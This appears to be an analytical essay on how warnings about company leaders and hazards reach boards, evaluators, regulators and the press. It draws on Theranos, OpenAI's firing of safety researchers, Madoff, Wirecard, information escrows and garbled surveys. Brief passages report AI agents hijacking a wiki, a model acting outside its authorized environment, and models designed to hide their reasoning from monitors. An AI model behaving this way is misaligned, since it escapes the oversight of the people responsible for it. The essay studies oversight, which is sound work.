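Tyler Shultz, the grandson of a Theranos director, worked in the company's laboratory in 2013 and 2014. Theranos claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Shultz found that its machines gave inconsistent results, that staff discarded inconvenient data and that the company exaggerated the machines' accuracy. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, in one set of samples, the syphilis test detected 65% of known infections on the first run and 80% on the second, although Theranos claimed a rate of 95%.

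Shultz emailed Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, replied scornfully, dismissing his analysis. Shultz resigned and took his concerns to his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state. George Shultz said the company's people could not convince him that his grandson was stupid, but had convinced him that his grandson was wrong.

The Theranos board included Henry Kissinger, two former senators, a former defense secretary, and retired military commanders, but hardly any of them knew how to evaluate a blood test. George Shultz had helped recruit several of them, so a director reassured by the others' presence was partly relying on Shultz's judgment. Shultz had to choose between believing a recent graduate and believing a founder he admired, and he lacked the knowledge to check the data himself. Outside laboratory experts could have compared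 the company's machines with standard ones within weeks.

Even a persuaded board would have struggled to remove Holmes. John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018) reports that her shares carried more than 99% of the votes from late 2013. George Shultz later testified that directors never took votes because Holmes would do whatever she decided. The directors could still have resigned, questioned her in writing or gone to regulators, but few directors take such steps against a company they have praised in public.

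An earlier Theranos board did have the power to act. Carreyrou writes that two executives warned a director in 2008 that Holmes's revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The directors agreed to replace her as chief executive and called her in. She talked to them for about two hours, promised to change, and kept her job. Soon afterwards she fired both executives. Unlike OpenAI's board with Altman, the directors had given Holmes a chance to respond, but they seem to have accepted her answer without checking it.

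Tyler Shultz became a source for Carreyrou, then at The Wall Street Journal. Another former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to federal laboratory inspectors. Theranos's lawyers accused Shultz of revealing trade secrets, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defense. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022, though both had denied it. George Shultz eventually said publicly that he was proud of his grandson.

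### When a convinced board fails

Evidence about a chief executive doesn't show whether the company would survive a dismissal. Suppose OpenAI's directors had rated the organization's value to its mission at 100 under a leader they trusted, 60 under Altman, and 0 if it collapsed. Removing him would then make sense only if the chance of survival was above 60%. Stronger evidence of dishonesty might lower their rating under Altman to 40, and the threshold to 40%, but it would not stop 700 people from leaving. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. On that view, collapse would rate above 0, which would lower the threshold further, but few of the staff agreed with her.

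Directors can make a chief executive's removal more likely to last by preparing for it. They need a successor who will defend the decision, evidence they can publish, and some idea of how senior staff and major investors will react. Each of these requires talking to people who might tell the chief executive. If the directors consult ten people, and each independently has a 10% chance of leaking, the plan has about a 35% chance of staying secret. OpenAI's board avoided most of this risk by consulting hardly anyone, so it learned how strong the opposition was only after it had acted. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

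The board also had options short of removing Altman. It could have hired its own lawyers to check the memo, asked Altman for written answers about a few documented episodes, or required safety reviews to go directly to an independent director. The memo would still have mattered even if some of its stories had turned out to be wrong. The directors believed Altman would resist, and he might have. But if he had given a false answer in writing, the board would have had evidence it could show staff without naming Murati.

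Such inquiries attract less attention when directors regularly meet senior staff without the chief executive. If OpenAI's directors had rarely called its researchers before, a call to one of the two Sutskever had suggested could have alerted Altman that something was wrong.

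## Warnings to outside evaluators, regulators and the press

An employee who gets no satisfactory answer from executives or directors can take the warning to outside evaluators, regulators or journalists. These outsiders do not work for the chief executive and did not make the decision the warning criticizes. But they cannot inspect the company's logs or question its engineers whenever they like, so they can verify less. An employee who gives them enough detail to judge the warning may also break a confidentiality agreement.

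Suppose insiders give 100 sound warnings and 100 mistaken ones. Executives can see all the evidence and judge 95% of the warnings correctly, but they act on only 30% of those they believe, because acting is expensive. They therefore act on about 29 sound warnings and one or two mistaken ones. Journalists see less evidence and judge only 70% correctly, but they publish everything they believe, so they publish 70 sound warnings and 30 mistaken ones. With these invented numbers, going to journalists exposes more than twice as many real problems, but about 20 times as many people face a false accusation.

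Outsiders sometimes reveal what a company has kept private. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew about the hijacking for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers did. It has since conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards, and by early October it had alerted more than 100 organizations to misbehavior by its agents.

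### What evaluators can learn in six days

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records for six days. METR described the work as a "brief independent investigation" in the title of its report. The office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who has been questioning OpenAI about the breach, cites the report. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the report revealed more about the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. Many people in AI safety want evaluators to have more access so they can investigate such incidents thoroughly.

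Evaluators have so little time that they need employees to tell them where to look. If they can examine six of a company's 60 systems and only one holds the important evidence, they have a 10% chance of finding it by picking at random. If an employee names the right system, they are almost certain to find it.

Evaluators are well placed to receive hazard warnings because they understand the technical details and the company has told some of its staff to talk to them. But permission to discuss one incident does not cover everything an employee knows, and the company can usually work out who spoke. It can also end the evaluator's access, so the evaluator has a reason to be careful about taking an employee's side in public.

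### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher.

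Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research at the time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI reportedly found that the researchers' chats with him used disappearing messages, a Signal setting that deletes messages after a chosen time. Free Press Journal reports that only some of the three researchers had these chats, and dates the dismissals to October 1, the day The Wall Street Journal first reported them.

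The investigation reportedly began with a leak. On September 1, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve its performance while hiding more of its reasoning. Safety researchers call a model "monitorable" if they can reliably catch misbehavior by reading its written reasoning. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models had become less monitorable, and Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs, so both had reason to know about the subject of the leak and to talk to outsiders about related matters.

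| | Reason the researcher reports hearing from OpenAI | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood |
| Wang, co-leader of a program that sets out the case that models are safe | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
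| Balesni, who tested models for misalignment and took part in the Hugging Face investigation | He talked too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |

Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason for his dismissal orally, without details of what he had said or when, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". He wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

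OpenAI denies this. It told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A company spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader praised the researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

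In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, published on October 8, Korbak and colleagues denied being the source of The Information's article and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive, because the article had undermined their work on limits that several companies would accept. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since public alarm about hidden reasoning could also help people who campaign against it. They also wrote that Balesni had coordinated his work with board members and top executives. OpenAI could confirm or deny that without revealing anything about its models.

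Their letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The company said it agreed with the recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators, so the two sides disagree mainly about what the researchers did.

The disappearing messages are fairly weak evidence of a leak. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 20% chance that one of the researchers had leaked a design, and that 80% of leakers use disappearing messages with outside contacts, compared with 40% of other safety researchers. Finding the setting turned on would raise the chance to 33%. Either person in a Signal chat can turn it on for both, so Greenblatt may have been the one who did. But no one can use the deleted messages to clear the researchers.

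It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI wanted to punish them for their opinions. All three had called publicly in September for slower development or raised safety concerns. But hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the petition for a slower pace, so if OpenAI had been dismissing people for that opinion alone, it would have had many others to dismiss. These three stood out mainly for their access to sensitive information and, in at least two cases, their frequent contact with outsiders. That fits both OpenAI's account and the researchers' claim that the company wanted to discourage such contact.

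The public still does not know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled. Bloomberg reported that some of it was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may differ from the model designs The Wall Street Journal described. It is also unclear whether Greenblatt received any secret, who leaked to The Information, and whether the rules OpenAI applied existed when the messages went out. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation.

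The three researchers are now in the position of people accused through a whisper network. They say colleagues have heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, an accusation OpenAI never put to them. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to discuss former staff in public, but it could still tell them the charges in private, as Balesni has invited it to do. An outside lawyer could then compare the remaining messages with the policies in force at the time and tell the board which account the evidence supports.

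### The questions from House Democrats

Casar had been pressing OpenAI for answers since August 10, and the company replied on August 31. According to Casar's office, he told both OpenAI and Anthropic that they had been unwilling to provide the requested information, and set a new deadline of September 15. In his letter to Anthropic, he complained that the company had not revealed how often a model it used internally had acted outside its authorized environment.

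On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight exists. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

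According to Constantin, the lawmakers also noted that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives before the breach. They could ask about the employees' emails only because The New York Times had since reported on them. A company can answer an outsider's questions accurately and still leave out the most important warning, because the outsider does not know it exists.

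Democrats were the minority in the House, so they could not force OpenAI to answer, but other officials can. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent the company an investigative subpoena around the time of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether unofficial contact is too dangerous

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, who declined to take a side on the dismissals without knowing what the researchers had shared. But Bullock thought the law was probably right not to protect disclosures to outside AI safety groups.

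There are good reasons for that limit. An outside researcher's phone may be less secure than those of the company's staff, and the risk of losing a valuable secret grows with the number of contacts. If 50 employees each have a 1% chance per year of letting an important secret slip, the chance that at least one will in a given year is 39%. With ten authorized contacts, it is about 10%. OpenAI had a particular reason to be nervous that fall, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

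Those facts justify rules about who may talk to outsiders and about what, but not vague rules. An employee who does not know what the rules allow can stay safe only by saying nothing, even about things the company would have been happy to share. The reported phone checks make this worse, because colleagues may now expect the company to ask for their private messages too.

A company can reduce both dangers by naming the employees who may talk to an evaluator, writing down which subjects they may discuss, and giving them a secure channel that keeps a record. The record would protect employees from later accusations and help the company trace a real leak. But few employees would complain about management through a channel that management can read. For those complaints, the evaluator needs a separate contact whose messages the company cannot see. The contract should let employees use it to describe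 a danger, but not to disclose weights, code or design documents.

Telling a regulator is usually less risky for the company than telling the press, but regulators may not understand the warning or may not act on it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon warned the public on September 8, 2026, when he announced on the social platform X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

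*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Fortune, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the AP's requests for comment. Anthropic had said shortly before that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Skeptics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, but Coxon said his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

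His warning was about the direction of two companies, and the quoted posts contained little that a reader could check. A warning this general is unlikely to reveal a trade secret, but it also gives a regulator nothing specific to investigate. It is unclear whether he had first raised his fears with Anthropic's executives or directors, and if so, how they answered.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By early October, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) carried a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower", presumably Coxon, who had repeated his warning in testimony. No federal law had resulted by December.

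That month, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators verify its safety practices. On September 12, four days after Coxon's posts, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. NPR describes Altman's promise as a response to the safety concerns of the time, which included the resignation, the breaches at both companies and the hijacked wiki. Coxon may have hastened the promise, but the breaches would have put pressure on OpenAI even without him.

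More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had called for a slower pace in July, so most executives probably knew their staff were worried before Coxon spoke out. But he reached more people than private warnings and even petitions had, including voters and legislators, and he gave colleagues an occasion to agree in public under their own names. He could do this only once. Now that he has left, he no longer sees what happens inside the company, and any later warnings from him will depend on what current employees tell him.

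### Harry Markopolos and the SEC

Regulators can fail even when they receive a detailed warning years in advance. Harry Markopolos, a portfolio manager in Boston, began to study Bernard Madoff around 2000 because his employer wanted a product that could match Madoff's returns. Madoff managed money for wealthy people, charities and investment funds, and claimed to buy shares in large American companies and use options to limit losses. In fact, he had stopped investing his clients' money and was using some clients' deposits to pay others' withdrawals.

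Markopolos concluded within hours that Madoff's returns were impossible. In a 2005 submission to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), he counted only seven losing months out of 174. Even an excellent strategy that lost money in one month out of seven would have had about 25. He also calculated that Madoff would have needed more options than existed on the exchange where Madoff claimed to trade. Both arguments relied on public information, so the SEC could check them without trusting Markopolos.

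The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, traced what happened to these warnings in a 2009 report.

| Submission | Where it stalled |
|---|---|
| May 2000, to the Boston office | Kotz found no evidence that Boston passed it to New York, where Madoff's firm was based |
| March 2001, to the Boston office | Boston sent it to New York, which decided within about a day not to pursue it |
| October 2005, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" | Boston found it credible; New York opened an investigation but mostly examined whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser |

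The last submission contained about 30 red flags. The New York office gave the case to a junior lawyer with little experience of this kind of fraud. Her team discounted Markopolos partly because he had neither invested with Madoff nor worked for him, and they suspected he wanted a reward. They turned down his offers of further evidence.

The SEC staff still came very close to catching Madoff. When he testified in May 2006, he gave them the number of his account at the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for brokers. He later told Kotz that he expected them to call the depository and thought he was finished. They never obtained the records. The staff also asked another regulator about Madoff's options on a particular date, learned that he had none, and did nothing further. Madoff agreed to register as an adviser, and the SEC closed the case in January 2008. He confessed that December.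 By then, his clients had lost close to $20 billion of their own money.

Kotz counted six substantive complaints about Madoff, three examinations and two investigations between 1992 and 2008. At one point, SEC teams from Washington and New York were both examining Madoff, and neither knew about the other until he told them. The examinations helped him reassure nervous investors, because he could say the SEC had looked at his firm and found no fraud. Kotz found no evidence that personal connections to Madoff's family had influenced the staff's work.

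### Wirecard

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded quickly to warnings about the payments company Wirecard by acting against the people who gave them. In 2018 Pav Gill, a lawyer at Wirecard's Singapore office, helped start an internal inquiry into suspected false contracts. He says the company then forced him out. His mother contacted journalists, and in January 2019 the Financial Times began publishing what his documents showed. Wirecard denied the allegations and accused the newspaper of working with short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls.

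On February 18, BaFin banned investors from opening new short positions in Wirecard for two months. It had never done this for a single company's shares. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma, and several traders, on suspicion of market manipulation. A law firm hired by the newspaper found no evidence of collusion, and prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020.

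Wirecard had collapsed by then. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts in Asia probably did not exist. Its chief executive, Markus Braun, has denied wrongdoing and described himself as a victim of others.

BaFin had some grounds to suspect the traders. Short positions had grown before articles appeared, and prosecutors had passed on Wirecard's claim that traders were trying to extort it. The European markets authority supported the short-selling ban. But traders can manipulate a share price with well-timed true information, so evidence against them did not show that Wirecard's accounts were honest. BaFin pursued the traders itself and left the accounts mostly to a private accounting watchdog, which had few staff and took more than a year. BaFin treated the parent company as a technology business and directly supervised only its bank.

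Investors read the ban as a sign that the regulator believed Wirecard. The regulator's response was worse than inaction in one respect, because anyone with new evidence about Wirecard now had to consider that sharing it might lead to a criminal complaint. Markopolos could at least keep writing to the SEC while it ignored him.

Both regulators considered a sender's possible motives instead of checking the claims. Motive is a good reason to doubt someone's account of a private conversation, but it matters much less for a claim about a bank balance, which the bank can confirm no matter who asks.

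### What a regulator needs to use a tip

Someone at the regulator has to know which fact would settle the matter and who can confirm it. In Madoff's case the depository could, and in Wirecard's case the Asian banks could. Suppose an employee tells a state attorney general that an AI company ran dangerous tests without proper monitoring. An official with technical help can ask for the monitoring records of particular tests on particular dates, and compare them with the records of a cloud provider or of an organization the models attacked. The official would learn more this way than by asking the company whether it takes safety seriously. Evaluators such as METR could supply some of that expertise, if regulators hire ones that do not depend on the company for access.

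One named person must also be responsible for each tip from when it arrives until it is answered. The SEC's Boston office believed Markopolos, but the New York office made the decision, and BaFin could assume that the accounting watchdog was dealing with the balance sheet. The SEC later built a central database that makes tips harder to lose, but someone still has to decide when a case needs a more experienced investigator. Offices could easily leave AI tips to one another, since a single incident may involve consumer protection, computer crime, securities law and a state's safety law.

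The person responsible for a tip may be too junior, too busy or wrong, so the regulator needs a rule that sends some tips higher automatically. A tip might go to a senior official whenever it alleges very large harm and nobody has checked its central claim with an independent source. Closing the tip would require a written reason. This rule would have sent the 2005 submission to a senior official. Even if the staff had seen only a one in 1,000 chance that $10 billion was missing, the expected loss would have been $10 million, far more than the cost of requesting one account record.

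The rule should not require anyone to announce an investigation or restrict the company during the check. A quiet request to an independent source puts little burden on an honest company and can clear it before a false story spreads. If Madoff had really owned the shares, the depository's records would have shown it within days, and Markopolos would have had to explain his mistake.

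## Reporting systems meant to bring warnings out early

Many people who notice a problem keep quiet because they fear being the first to complain or being identified by their complaint. Economists, lawyers and safety engineers have designed reporting systems to reduce these fears, and researchers have tested some of these systems outside AI.

### Information escrows

An information escrow is a service that holds a confidential report and releases it only under a condition set in advance, usually that someone else reports the same person. In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ayres and Unkovic proposed using escrows for harassment complaints at universities and for whistleblowing at companies. They argue that potential accusers hold back because coming forward first is risky. An escrow releases their reports together, even if they were filed years apart. Someone who files does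 not know whether she is the first, but she knows that nobody will act on her report alone.

Suppose three employees have each caught a chief executive lying to the board. Each would report it openly with a probability of 10%, but would file a report in an escrow with a probability of 50%. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least two accounts emerge is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 with open reports, and

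3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5 with the escrow.

The escrow raises the chance from about 3% to 50%. But a director can also investigate after a single open report, so the escrow is better only if its 50% is higher than the chance that at least one person speaks openly.

| Witnesses | At least one open report | At least two open reports | Escrow releases the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
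| 2 | 19% | 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 50% |
| 4 | 34% | 5% | 69% |

These figures are for the case where everyone who would have spoken openly uses the escrow instead. With three witnesses, the board is almost twice as likely to hear something. With only one, the escrow does harm, because a person who might have spoken openly files a report that never reaches the board.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a more realistic case, in which professors harass between one and four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly, that 5% of those would switch to an escrow if one existed, and that 15% of the victims who would otherwise stay silent would use it. The escrow raised the average chance of an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, although almost three-quarters of the reports were never matched. When the escrow required three reports instead of two, 97% went unmatched, and there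 were slightly fewer investigations than with no escrow. An escrow also slightly reduced investigations if 70% of victims were already willing to complain openly. Ayres and Unkovic based their assumptions on informally asking professors and students, so the simulation is more reliable for judging when escrows help than for estimating how much they help.

Similar services have had very different results. In 2004, 773 people at Yale gave an escrow a total of 5,143 names of people they would like to date, and it matched 856 couples. A Nebraska court program that held secret settlement offers received 252 offers and settled one case.

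An escrow can also produce better evidence than open complaints. After a public accusation, a second accuser may copy the first or reinterpret an old memory to fit it. Two people who filed without knowing about each other cannot have done this, so if both describe the same unusual detail, their accounts strongly support each other.

### What breaks an escrow

Distrust of the escrow holder sharply reduces the chance of a release, because at least two people must trust the holder enough to file. If doubts cut each witness's chance of filing from 50% to 20%, the chance that at least two of three file falls from 50% to about 10%. Ayres and Unkovic want the escrow to be legally separate from the employer, which might otherwise press the holder to search the files.

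Requiring two reports protects the innocent leader of a small team fairly well. If each of 20 colleagues has a 2% chance of filing a false or mistaken report, the chance of at least one is 33%, but the chance of at least two is only 6%. For a leader with 100 colleagues, the chance of at least two is about 60%. A holder who only counts reports would release many false ones about people who manage large staffs.

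Two people can also collude. Evidence that they worked for the accused at different times and live in different cities makes this less likely. Ayres and Unkovic would also let the holder reject reports that seem made in bad faith. A friend of the accused might file a fake report to learn whether a real one exists. Their design makes this risky by sending matched reports straight to the authorities, who would then examine the fake one too. Depositors could not withdraw a report for a year or two, but they could turn it into an open complaint at any time.

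The accused may first hear of a charge years after the event, with only a faded memory to set against the accuser's dated record. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people deposit their own account of an incident they fear someone will misinterpret. This would not help against an invented incident, because the accused would not have known to record anything.

In a small field, an escrow keeps a source secret only until two reports match. Once an investigator asks a manager about two incidents in a team of six, the manager can probably guess who reported them. A field-wide escrow would still have more potential witnesses to draw on than a single company's, because leaders and their former staff move between organizations.

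Escrows are a poor choice for urgent hazards, because an engineer who thinks next week's test is unsafe cannot wait for a colleague to file the same concern.

### Callisto and encrypted escrows

Callisto runs an escrow for survivors of sexual violence, open to anyone in the US with an active university email address. A survivor can write a private log of what happened, enter the perpetrator in a matching system, or do both. Callisto's *Connecting Survivors* says that survivors identify the perpetrator by something unique, such as a phone number, email address or social media handle. According to West Virginia University, if another survivor has entered the same identifier, a counselor offers to put the survivors in touch to discuss their options. Callisto shares nothing with the university. It says it has found matches involving more than two survivors.

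Callisto's earlier system sent matched survivors to their own school's office for sex discrimination complaints. According to the New York Health Foundation, Callisto began planning in 2018 to connect them with an attorney instead and to match people across institutions. The attorney would explain their options, from telling the police to going public.

Ayres and Unkovic had considered letting matched victims decide together what to do, but preferred automatic forwarding. They worried that some people would file false reports just to learn who else had complained. Callisto's approach gives survivors more control, which probably encourages more of them to file, but a match may not lead to any action.

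Cryptography can reduce the need to trust a single holder of reports. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes a system in which several organizations hold the reports jointly, and no small group of them can open an unmatched one. Two reports match only if certain fields are the same, such as the identity of the accused and the type and severity of the offense. Each person who files a report also chooses how many matching reports must be revealed together with their own.

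Matching on identical fields suits accusations that fit standard categories better than it suits warnings about character, because one colleague may file a broken promise under "dishonesty" and another may file it under "mismanagement". An escrow for warnings about AI leaders would work better if it matched on the leader's identity alone and had a person compare the stories, but then depositors would have to trust that person. Psst.org, a nonprofit, takes roughly this approach. It offers tech workers an encrypted "digital safe" for their concerns, and its lawyers look for connections between the deposits.

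### Garbling

Garbling means randomly recording some reports that nobody made, so that a recorded report does not prove that a given person complained. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyzed the idea in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2018). In their model, a manager who misbehaves can threaten to punish anyone who reports it. If the company investigates only after complaints, the manager learns from any investigation that someone has complained, and in a team of three may know who it was.

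The company can weaken a manager's threat to retaliate by sometimes investigating when nobody has complained. The manager then has less reason to blame a particular worker. Workers also have less reason to keep quiet, because the company may investigate their manager anyway, and the manager may still suspect them.

The same method works for a survey. Suppose a company asks its staff whether a manager has ever told them to hide a safety problem. The system records every "yes" correctly, but it also records a random 20% of the "no" answers as "yes". If t is the share of staff who answered "yes", the share of records that say "yes" is

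t + 0.2 × (1 − t).

If 28% of the records say "yes", then

t = (0.28 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.10,

so 10% of staff answered "yes". Of every 28 records that say "yes", only ten are real, so the chance that a given one is real is about 36%. The board learns how common the problem is, but a manager who obtains the file cannot tell who complained.

How well garbling protects people depends on how many of them complain. If only 2% of staff answer "yes", about 9% of the recorded "yes" answers are real. If half of them do, 83% are real. Garbling therefore protects people least where the problem is most widespread, unless the company changes more of the answers.

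Some older surveys leave the randomizing to the person answering, who might roll a die and say "yes" on a one or a two whatever the truth. Nervous people often say "no" even when the die calls for a "yes", which makes each "yes" more suspicious. In a newer method, called hard garbling, the computer randomizes the answers, so respondents can't undo the protection, but they have to trust that the computer does this.

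### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested hard garbling at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh with more than 25,000 workers. Interviewers phoned workers from two of its plants outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They completed interviews with 2,245 workers from 112 teams. The researchers later dropped 101 interviews because one interviewer had not followed the procedure, and another because the worker was under 18.

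The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or garbled ones. Interviewers told the garbled group that the system would record every "yes" as a "yes", and would record at least one in five answers as "yes" regardless of what the workers said.

| Supervisor's behavior | Workers who said "yes" in the control group | Increase from garbling | Estimated "yes" rate in all garbled groups | Teams with at least one "yes" |
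|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 13.5% | 72% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 5.7% | 25% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 7.7% | 40% |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled. Two other changes had no clear effect overall: having interviewers first chat with workers about family and hobbies, and not asking for the worker's team or supervisor. Based on what workers said about using the company's own complaint channels, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that those channels would have revealed much less, detecting sexual harassment of 1.9% of workers and physical harassment of 1.0%.

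The extra reports do not seem to come from confusion. About 9% of the garbled group got at least one question about the method wrong, but treating all of these workers' answers as "no" reduced the increases only slightly. Garbling also made no difference to answers to a later sensitive question that interviewers asked everyone directly. However, the script told workers that the system was "set up so that it's safe to report an issue", and this assurance may have persuaded some of them more than the mathematics did. Boudreau and colleagues suggest testing the same script with only one forced "yes" in 100.

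Workers also had little reason to lie, since the company's leaders received only overall results. A worker who wants a supervisor's job might behave differently if each recorded "yes" could affect the supervisor's career. Workers with enough schooling for promotion did not consistently react more strongly to garbling, but they had nothing to gain in the experiment. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first garbling reports enough that people are willing to complain, and then strengthening the response while keeping the garbling the same. Stronger enforcement should reduce honest complaints by deterring real misconduct, but it gives liars no reason to stop.

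Among teams with one worker who reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that victims are often isolated, so a rule requiring two complaints would miss most cases. This is a serious objection to escrows, but the figure may exaggerate the isolation because it is based on about seven workers per team, and the teams averaged 53 people. If 7.7% of an average team would answer "yes", that would be about four people, typically under two supervisors. An escrow open to everyone could find matches that the sample missed.

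At a small AI organization, the main difficulty is that the estimate of how many people complained is imprecise. Suppose two of 20 employees answer "yes". If the computer randomly decides, separately for each "no", whether to change it to "yes", the estimate of 10% has a typical error of about 11 percentage points, so the board cannot tell two complaints from none. If the computer instead chooses exactly four of the 20 people in advance and records them as "yes" whatever they answer, the error falls to about three points. But a leak would then reveal more, because six recorded "yes" answers would mean that at least two people had complained.

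Because most recorded complaints in such a survey may be false, no company should dismiss a manager over one. It could send the manager on a training course or look more closely at the manager's conduct in the next annual review. If the results suggest hidden safety problems, the board could have an outsider check a sample of the department's safety reports, a reasonable precaution even if nobody had complained.

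### What hotline records show

Hotlines are much more common than escrows or garbled surveys. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed US companies to have an internal system for accounting complaints, and the EU directive requires internal channels at organizations with 50 or more staff, according to U4, which publishes research on corruption.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems, which did not share names or the text of the reports. About 55% were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% about business integrity and 8% about workplace safety. Only 0.7% were about accounting, the subject the law had required the hotlines to cover.

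Companies with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. Stubben and Welch summarize an earlier draft of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation above average, which would put it roughly in the top sixth, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years than an average company, and its settlements were 20.4% lower. In that draft, Stubben and Welch found no evidence that greater hotline use led to more reports to regulators.

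The number of reports depends on how many problems a company has and what share of them its employees report. Suppose employees report 60 of 100 problems at one company and 40 of 200 at another. The first company's hotline is busier, but the second company has 160 problems that management does not know about, compared with 40 at the first. In the draft, companies with weaker governance or more signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less.

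Good managers may both encourage reports and run companies that attract fewer lawsuits, so the study does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A sudden rise in reports at one company can also mean that something has gone badly wrong. A board could learn more by comparing hotline use with the results of a garbled survey. If the survey suggests that 10% of staff have seen a problem and only 1% have used the hotline, most of those who have seen a problem are keeping quiet or telling someone else.

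Some hotlines don't work. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes tried to report four cases of alleged misconduct to nearly 250 companies. At about a fifth of them, he ran into an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email, according to ProMarket. Most companies responded promptly once a report got through. Any director could test their own company's hotline this way in an afternoon.

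A working hotline can affect even a company's top executives. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes a tip at Chemours, a chemical company, that led to the departure of its chief executive and chief financial officer. Chemours later said its internal review had not resulted in any material misstatement of its accounts.

Stubben, Burris and colleagues, in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, analyzed more than two million hotline reports and found that managers were more likely to consider second-hand reports credible, and to act on them, than first-hand ones. This may be because someone who reports what happened to a colleague is less likely to have a personal quarrel with the accused. The managers' greater trust does not show that second-hand reports were more accurate, and investigators still have to find out whether several reports come from one source.

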